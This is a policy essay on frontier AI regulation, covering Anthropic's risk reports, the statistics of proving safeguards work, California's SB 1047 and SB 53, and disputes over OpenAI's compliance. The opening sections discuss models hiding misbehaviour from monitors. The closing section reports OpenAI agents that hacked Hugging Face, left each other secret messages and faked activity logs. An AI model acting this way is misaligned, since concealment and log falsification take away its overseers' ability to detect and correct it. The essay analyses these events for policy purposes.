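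The risk report's section on automated research addresses Anthropic's concern that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it, or that power shifts suddenly between groups or countries. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February version did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. By August, the company's best tests on research tasks could no longer measure improvement because the models scored too high, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic still held that its models were below the threshold at which it would add safeguards. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had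 already passed the company's early warning threshold.

### What three million trials would show

As the argument for low risk shifts from models' inability to cause harm to the safeguards on them, a regulator might ask a developer to measure how often those safeguards fail. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and that one success in 100 leads to a catastrophe. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000, the safeguards must fail less than once in a million attempts. The developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, according to the 3/*n* bound used in drug trials. One failure would raise the number to about 4.7 million. Meeting Buhl and colleagues' example threshold of 1 in 10 million would take 300 million trials without a failure.

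Computers can run millions of attempts, but making those attempts independent is harder. If a developer generates three million attempts by varying 300 basic methods, and the variants of each method tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 300 trials. If every attempt fails, that shows only that fewer than about 1 in 100 methods work.

Even that figure assumes that attackers choose their methods the way testers do, but attackers adapt to the safeguards. Suppose one method always gets through, but only one random attempt in a billion would hit on it. The measured failure rate would be very low until somebody found the method and shared it, after which the safeguards would fail close to 100% of the time for anyone who used it. A regulator would therefore want to know how much skill and time it takes to find a working method and how quickly the developer would notice and close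 it, neither of which is measured by failure rates on random attempts.

The statistical evidence is weaker for misalignment, because the model under test may affect whether anyone sees a failure. Of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, 9.2 million had signs of internet access that called for a closer look. If that review catches every serious incident and finds nothing worse than the four known break-ins, the bound on anything worse is about 3 divided by 9.2 million, or 1 in 3 million transcripts. If the search catches only a share *s* of such incidents, the bound becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), where *n* is the number of transcripts. If the model hides well enough that the search catches only one incident in 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 3,000. If the search catches none, there is no bound, however many transcripts Anthropic reads. Nobody can estimate *s* for concealed misbehaviour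 without knowing how well the model can conceal it, so the calculation depends on Anthropic's first claim. Anthropic also used Claude for the closer look, and Claude may share blind spots with the models it is checking.

### Deciding without a measured probability

Few people who want proof of safety for AI expect a measured failure rate, and older industries often manage without one. Those industries reduce the need for it by using several layers of safeguards. If an attack has to get past three separate layers, and each stops all but 1 attempt in 100, only one attempt in a million gets past all three. The developer can test each layer with about 300 trials without a failure, or 900 in total, whereas testing the whole system would require three million.

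This advantage disappears if the layers share a weakness. If one in ten of the attempts that beat the first layer also beats the other two, the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A careful reviewer would therefore ask the developer to test the later layers on attempts that have already beaten the earlier ones, and would check that every layer is switched on. The August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, which led the company to judge past risk to be higher.

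Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, are more hopeful about safeguards than METR's review would suggest. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and, with enough investment, can keep pace with more capable models. They point out that the misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, as they would expect if abilities grow gradually. Developers who rely on safeguards therefore have some reason to expect a warning before a catastrophe. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. If they are right that the methods exist and companies neglect them, that is a good argument for having a regulator inspect safeguards, even if it cannot quantify the risk.

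Monitoring and staged release let a developer gather more evidence after the first decision. Someone using a model to build a weapon needs many answers over a long time, so a monitor that misses the first request may catch a later one. A developer can also give a new model to a few vetted organisations, watch what happens, and widen access later. This works well for common, visible problems. But a few weeks without an incident are little evidence about an event that a regulator wants to keep below 1 in 100,000 a year, and nobody can recall a model after a thief has copied it.

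That leaves expert judgment, which METR used to reach its own conclusion. Drug law also relies on it in its "substantial evidence" standard. A frontier AI law could do the same, but the outcome would depend on how the standard was worded. With the same evidence and reviewers, Anthropic's models of July 2026 would have passed if the law required only that experts' best guess was that the risk was low, but failed if it required the developer to have confidently ruled out dangerous misalignment. Under a numerical threshold, the regulator would have had to work out what number "low" stood for.

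So a developer today could meet a duty to persuade careful experts that its current models are probably safe enough, but not a duty to demonstrate that the risk from either misalignment or misuse is below 1 in 100,000. A law that set such a limit would in practice ban new frontier models until the science improved. Some supporters would welcome that, but they should then argue for the law as a ban.

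No such law applied to Anthropic in October, and the company's own policy may not have served in its place. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the latest version drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin reads the policy correctly, even a much harsher review would not have obliged Anthropic to stop.

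In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to check and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other companies and independent scientists can work out what a good standard would be. Her argument supports disclosure as the way to make proof of safety possible later.

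Outside review conflicts with companies' interest in secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much more access than for the misalignment review and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk. A regulator could require companies to hand over such evidence in confidence, but then outside scientists could not check the regulator's interpretation of it.

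## California's SB 1047: from proof of safety to reasonable care

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, in February 2024. Its first version called for developers to rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model. The version the legislature passed in August called for reasonable care instead, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No version required developers to wait for state approval, but the bill moved from something close to an affirmative safety demonstration to something close to ordinary negligence law, mostly through changes to a few words in the standard.

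### An inability argument in the text of a bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and models that performed about as well. Before training one, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make that determination, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and possible later changes to the model.

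The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and threats of similar severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out.

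A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the bill allowed a comparison instead. The developer could make the determination if the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had a positive determination. This helped companies catching up with their rivals, but not a company building the most capable model so far.

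That company could still train its model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that the model would not have a hazardous capability or that the safeguards would prevent the harm. After training, the developer tested the model and could try again to make the determination. If it succeeded, it told a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, the basis for its decision. The developer did not need the office's agreement, but it lost the benefit of the determination if it had overlooked a risk, or a weakness in its tests, that another developer or a standards body had already identified.

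The February bill let a developer argue either that its model lacked dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards were adequate, with lighter duties for the first argument. A developer with the doubts Anthropic had about Claude Opus 4 fifteen months later could not have made a positive safety determination and would have had to rely on its safeguards.

### From assurance to care

By 16 April, legislators had made the early determination in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) optional by changing "shall" to "may", and had renamed it a "limited duty exemption". Business groups were not satisfied. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had called the requirements confusing and infeasible. It later argued that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to test a model to qualify for the exemption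 but could not train it until they qualified.

CalChamber was right that an exemption before training made little sense for a new kind of model. But developers could still train such a model without the exemption, under the heavier duties, so CalChamber was wrong to claim that the bill stopped them.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption. Besides the problem of timing, it saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. After that, every developer of a covered model had the same duties, and an inability argument was just one kind of evidence a developer could offer.

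The committee also tightened the rule on release. Earlier drafts required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which the committee thought might mean only that the developer should try not to release it. The committee changed the wording to "shall not". From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. This requirement was close to licensing, although the committee insisted that the bill did not create a state licensing regime. The final bill kept the audits but dropped the certificate as a condition of release.

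The June text still required "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August, legislators replaced this with reasonable care. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* attributes many of the August amendments to Anthropic.

Reasonable assurance concerns what a developer can show about the model, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. To provide reasonable assurance, the developer of the model with inconclusive virology results would need evidence that the safeguards work, and unresolved doubt would count against it. Under a reasonable care standard, it could release the model while still unsure if it had run the tests and added the protections that a prudent company would.

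### What the legislature passed

The California Legislature's final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered new versions of those models if retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

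| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model; be able to shut down every copy under its control; write a safety protocol and publish it, with redactions |
| Before release, or internal use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm; keep test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests; take reasonable care to put safeguards in place |
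| Within 30 days after first use or release | Send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General |
| Every year | Review the protocol; renew the statement; from 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish the audit report, with redactions |

The "critical harms" were much the same disasters as in February, but the bill now excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The February text had counted only harms that would be much harder to cause without the model. The committee pointed out the odd result that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife.

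The bill still banned developers from releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because the ban covered internal use, it applied to the kind of risk that METR later reviewed at Anthropic. It also depended on the risk itself, so a developer could in principle take reasonable care and still violate it.

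Retraining was a harder problem because the bill held the original developer responsible for versions of its model that others had retrained, unless the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee noted OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, and it was not sure that any developer could meet this responsibility. The difficulty is greatest for open models, which anyone can download and alter. The shutdown duty, however, did not extend to copies outside the developer's control.

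The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those maximums were $20 million and $60 million. The fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that skipped its tests would not have paid them if no such harm or threat resulted. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

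Under the final bill, the Attorney General's main tool before any harm occurred was an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. The Attorney General could seek one to enforce any part of the bill, including the ban on release, but could seek fines only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The February version had required harm or an imminent threat for injunctions but not for fines.

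This let the state halt releases, but only if officials persuaded a judge that the risk was unreasonable. The Attorney General could read the full safety protocol and audit reports on request, but the developer did not have to report the outcome of its risk assessment until 30 days after release, so officials might have learned of the danger too late.

### The Hand formula

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A common way to explain it is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

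*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of the loss.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and protects against a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage. (All figures in these examples are invented.) If the safeguard lowers the chance of the attack from 6% to 1%, it prevents an average of 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million of damage, and the developer has to install it. If it lowers the chance from 2% to 1%, it prevents only $5 million, and the developer may leave it out. The dividing line is a reduction of four percentage points, and developers and courts have no existing test that can determine which side of it a safeguard falls on.

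When the potential loss is larger, a smaller reduction in its probability is enough to justify a safeguard, but that probability is no easier to measure. If an attack with a biological weapon would kill 10,000 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $100 billion. Reasonable care would then require the same safeguard if it reduced the probability of the attack by 1 in 5,000. Someone who thinks the original risk is 1 in 1,000 will want the safeguard, unlike someone who thinks it is 1 in a million.

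The formula also permits some risks that a fixed limit would forbid. Suppose the yearly chance of that $100 billion attack is 1 in 10,000, ten times the level that Wasil and colleagues use as an example. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, so Hand's formula would not require the developer to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk completely.

Delaying a release is also a precaution. Suppose the developer would lose $500 million in sales by holding back the model with inconclusive virology results to run a study of novices. Reasonable care then requires the study only if it is expected to lower the chance of the $100 billion attack by at least half a percentage point. The study can lower that chance only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result.

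### Deterrence or enforcement before harm

Anthropic had argued for this shift towards negligence in July, when it wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee declining to support the bill as it stood and proposing to rely on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before a disaster, officials could act only if a company had no protocol, did not follow its protocol or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent. After a disaster, a company would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice and that shortfall materially contributed to the disaster.

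Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that detailed rules could risk "locking the industry in" to poor practices. Liability, in its view, would let companies use what they know and change course quickly.

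In the letter, Anthropic also explained why a developer should be held responsible for what a criminal does with its product. Courts would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically prevent it, but a developer can train a model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

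Deterrence is weaker when the damage could exceed what a company is able to pay. A company worth $50 billion that could cause $500 billion of damage stands to lose only a tenth of that amount. If it weighs only its own losses, it will spend too little on precautions, even if it estimates the risk correctly. A company that thinks the risk is imaginary will spend even less. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting honest sceptics choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster this large.

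Legislators accepted about half of what Anthropic wanted. They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill, limited the fines, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. They kept the audits, the 72-hour reporting deadline and the injunctions. Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's 21 August letter to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He still thought the injunctions could allow overreach, but expected the burden to be manageable if officials were judicious.

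In the August letter, Amodei also argued against relying on disclosure alone. If companies only have to publish their plans, they can announce very weak ones and face only public disapproval. He therefore wanted "harder incentives" as well, such as liability or rules on insurance. He thought that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established.

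### Whether "reasonable care" was too vague

Neither developers nor auditors could look up what reasonable care required. Yet under the bill, auditors had to check compliance with all its duties, including the duty of care. In August, Anthropic worried that the ambiguity of that duty could draw audits away from the core safety questions.

One reply is that developers are already subject to this standard, because negligence law applies to AI companies as it does to everybody else. Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing law. This answers only part of the complaint, because it was unclear how far existing law made a developer responsible for a stranger's crime, and the bill would have made such liability more likely. A company could reasonably worry more about a vague duty if it was more likely to have to pay for breaching it.

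Another reply is that courts can look at what others in the industry do. The final bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could not excuse itself merely by showing that its rivals were just as careless. Hand took the same view in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few of their competitors did so.

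Precise rules also go out of date. The committee expected this to happen even to the 10^26 threshold, because models of that size might turn out to be harmless, or models a tenth as large might become dangerous. A law that named the best tests of 2024 would have become outdated because models outgrow tests, as Anthropic's models did with its research tasks.

These are good reasons to prefer a general standard to a detailed code, but they do not make the standard clear. Negligence law is fairly predictable for car accidents because courts have decided so many cases. Catastrophes caused with the help of AI should be rare, so there would be few judgments to clarify what the standard requires. Under SB 1047, annual audits and guidance from state agencies would have had to define much of what "reasonable care" meant. Good audits could have gradually clarified the standard, but bad ones would have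 confirmed Anthropic's fears.

### Supporters and opponents

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set the rules, and that a state law could slow progress and drive companies and talent out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported.

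The argument for leaving regulation to the federal government depends on whether Congress would act. Anthropic agreed that national security risks might be best handled federally, but did not expect Congress to pass anything in time. Democrats in Congress also disagreed with Wiener, a fellow Democrat, on the bill's merits. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the latest amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's design.

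Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. The $100 million threshold exempted start-ups that trained small models. It was less helpful to start-ups that built on large open models, because they needed a big developer to keep releasing them.

Leading researchers also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University also opposed the bill because she feared that it would damage open models and academic research.

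### The veto

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous (Michigan Public, 2024) and that the public might get a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He was right about the coverage, since a new model that cost $5 million to train would have escaped the bill even if its developer had built it to design viruses, and the state agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor. But this is a reason to cover dangerous small models as well as large ones.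 Newsom accepted a size limit a year later when he signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations.

Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to even basic functions, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill deliberately attached its duties to the model, whatever its use. This suits the risk in question, because a general chatbot may not be in a high-risk setting until someone asks it for help with a pathogen. Newsom's approach would work better for systems that choose whom to hire or treat. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, added that the safeguards Newsom described mostly amounted to having a policy, saying what it was and following it. That describes much of the bill fairly but omits the ban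 on release.

Finally, Newsom objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and might not keep pace with the technology, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill was more flexible than his objection suggests. Developers would have written their own protocols and reviewed them every year, and the agency would have updated the computing thresholds annually from 2027.

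But Newsom had a point about the evidence. When the committee examined the bill in June, the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under it, so legislators were writing rules for models that nobody had yet tested. Anthropic had warned in an August letter that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and it activated its stronger protections for Opus 4 nine months later. By then, Newsom had asked a group of academics and other experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on it.

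## California's SB 53: publish a safety plan and follow it

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Since 1 January 2026 the law has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. No official has to approve the plan or the models, and the law doesn't limit how much risk a plan may allow.

### From the veto to a transparency law

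The experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto finished their work in June 2025. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), outlined an approach called "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about their models, and it gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

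Some of the same experts explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. It also addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out the recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. One version would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check that developers followed their own plans, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee chose the late date to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits, and developers must only describe how they use third parties.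 Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that modest state bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

Removing the audits took away much of the bill's means of verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

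### What developers have to do

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later retraining. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition would therefore seem to exclude an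 attack in which a human hacker used a model to do $2 billion of damage, as long as the hacker stayed in charge.

| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| At all times | Large developers | Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year |
| By the day of each release | All covered developers | Publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers |
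| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers | Send the state Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Report it to the same office |
| Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All covered developers | Tell the police or another suitable authority |

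The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protections the company then applies, the security of unreleased models, and risks from internal use. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

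Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) points out that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. A salesperson who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

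The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. The law also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

### A company writes the rule that binds it

Suppose two large companies each build a model whose virology test results are inconclusive. The first company's plan promises strong protections whenever the company cannot rule out that a model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The second company's plan promises them only if tests confirm that a model would give such help. If both companies release their models without the protections, only the first has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. Both companies must publish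 a summary of their test results.

The first company could also change its plan. The law requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so it could apparently relax the rule, release the model, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

No section of SB 53 requires developers to take due care, although its opening findings say that safety will depend in part on their doing so. Brookings, a think tank, describes the law as creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", but the statute does not support this reading. Under SB 53, courts can ask whether a company kept its promises, and they can still apply ordinary negligence law.

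### How publication might make models safer

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined disclosure rules from many industries. In their account, such a rule works when people notice the information and act differently because of it, and the company then notices their reaction and improves. This is more likely if the information reaches people when they are making a decision, in a form that lets them compare companies.

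Their best-known example is Los Angeles, where restaurants have had to display hygiene grades since 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, who later co-wrote the California report, and two colleagues found that better data did not support this estimate. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades appeared, and illness then fell even in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, so the grades may not have caused the drop in Los Angeles.

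Even if the grades had worked, customers would have less reason to punish a careless AI company. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect themselves, but a business that buys access to a model benefits from it, while the victims of a biological attack are likely to be strangers. The business would also struggle to compare suppliers, because each sets its own thresholds and there is no common grade.

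A closer parallel is the Toxics Release Inventory, to which US factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Pollution also harms outsiders, and newspapers and investors noticed the worst polluters. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, although factories estimated their own figures, so some of the fall may not have been real. But those reports had a common unit, pounds of a named chemical, which SB 53's reports lack.

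Employees are probably a stronger source of pressure. They can tell whether the company follows its plan, and skilled researchers can threaten to leave. Investors may worry about lawsuits. A published plan would help a victim who sues by showing which precautions the company itself had thought necessary.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), arguing that mandated disclosure usually fails because ordinary people don't read it or can't use it. This is less of a problem for SB 53, because the most important readers of its disclosures are specialists, journalists and officials. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure attracts lawmakers because it seems cheap and arouses little opposition, and that it can take the place of a rule that would do more. This argument applies better to SB 53. After the hack of Hugging Face,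 the San Francisco news site Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, and Newsom's office answered that he had signed SB 53.

The benefit the experts cared about most was evidence for lawmakers, and the quarterly summaries of internal risk have two weaknesses as a source of it. First, a company has to summarise "any assessment", so one that makes no assessment has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. A company's own plan may commit it to assessments, but the company decides how thorough they will be. Second, the law expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature and the federal government, but it does not mention sharing the summaries, which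 only staff with a specific need to know may see.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

The first dispute came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking the new law. OpenAI's safety plan at the time, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards.

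OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the plan, which it said required the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it wrote the rule itself and then explained what it meant while announcing the release. SB 53 has no rule for how a court should read an unclear plan, and the ambiguity makes this a weak case for a fine.

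The second complaint is harder to answer. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

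OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match particular regulations. That explanation does not account for the missing tiers. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so OpenAI's other evaluations could not have filled that gap. If the Attorney General proved the case, the maximum penalty would be $3 million with each release counted as a violation, or $12 million with each missing tier counted as one.

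Both complaints show that disclosure has some value, because a small nonprofit could compare a company's promises with its releases without special access. It is harder to tell whether other developers comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

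### The hack that the state did not have to hear about

The most serious known incident of the law's first year was the hack of Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. The deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services' homeland security division said at the same hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. For example, the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

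The law excludes deception only in tests meant to produce it, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it attributes the gap to the kind of test OpenAI was running. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the second part was arguably met but were unsure about the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The third part remains an obstacle because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

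Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require a company to establish that an incident reveals a new danger before the company has to report it, because a state collects reports to find that out. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. Officials would have learned little from a report under SB 53, which needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

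The public's knowledge of the hack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to study whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. These voluntary disclosures still influenced policy. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on wider incident reporting and mandatory independent verification (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Lawmakers did get evidence, as the experts had hoped, but not through SB 53's reporting rules. The public may not learn how many incidents companies have reported until 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing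 anonymised summaries.

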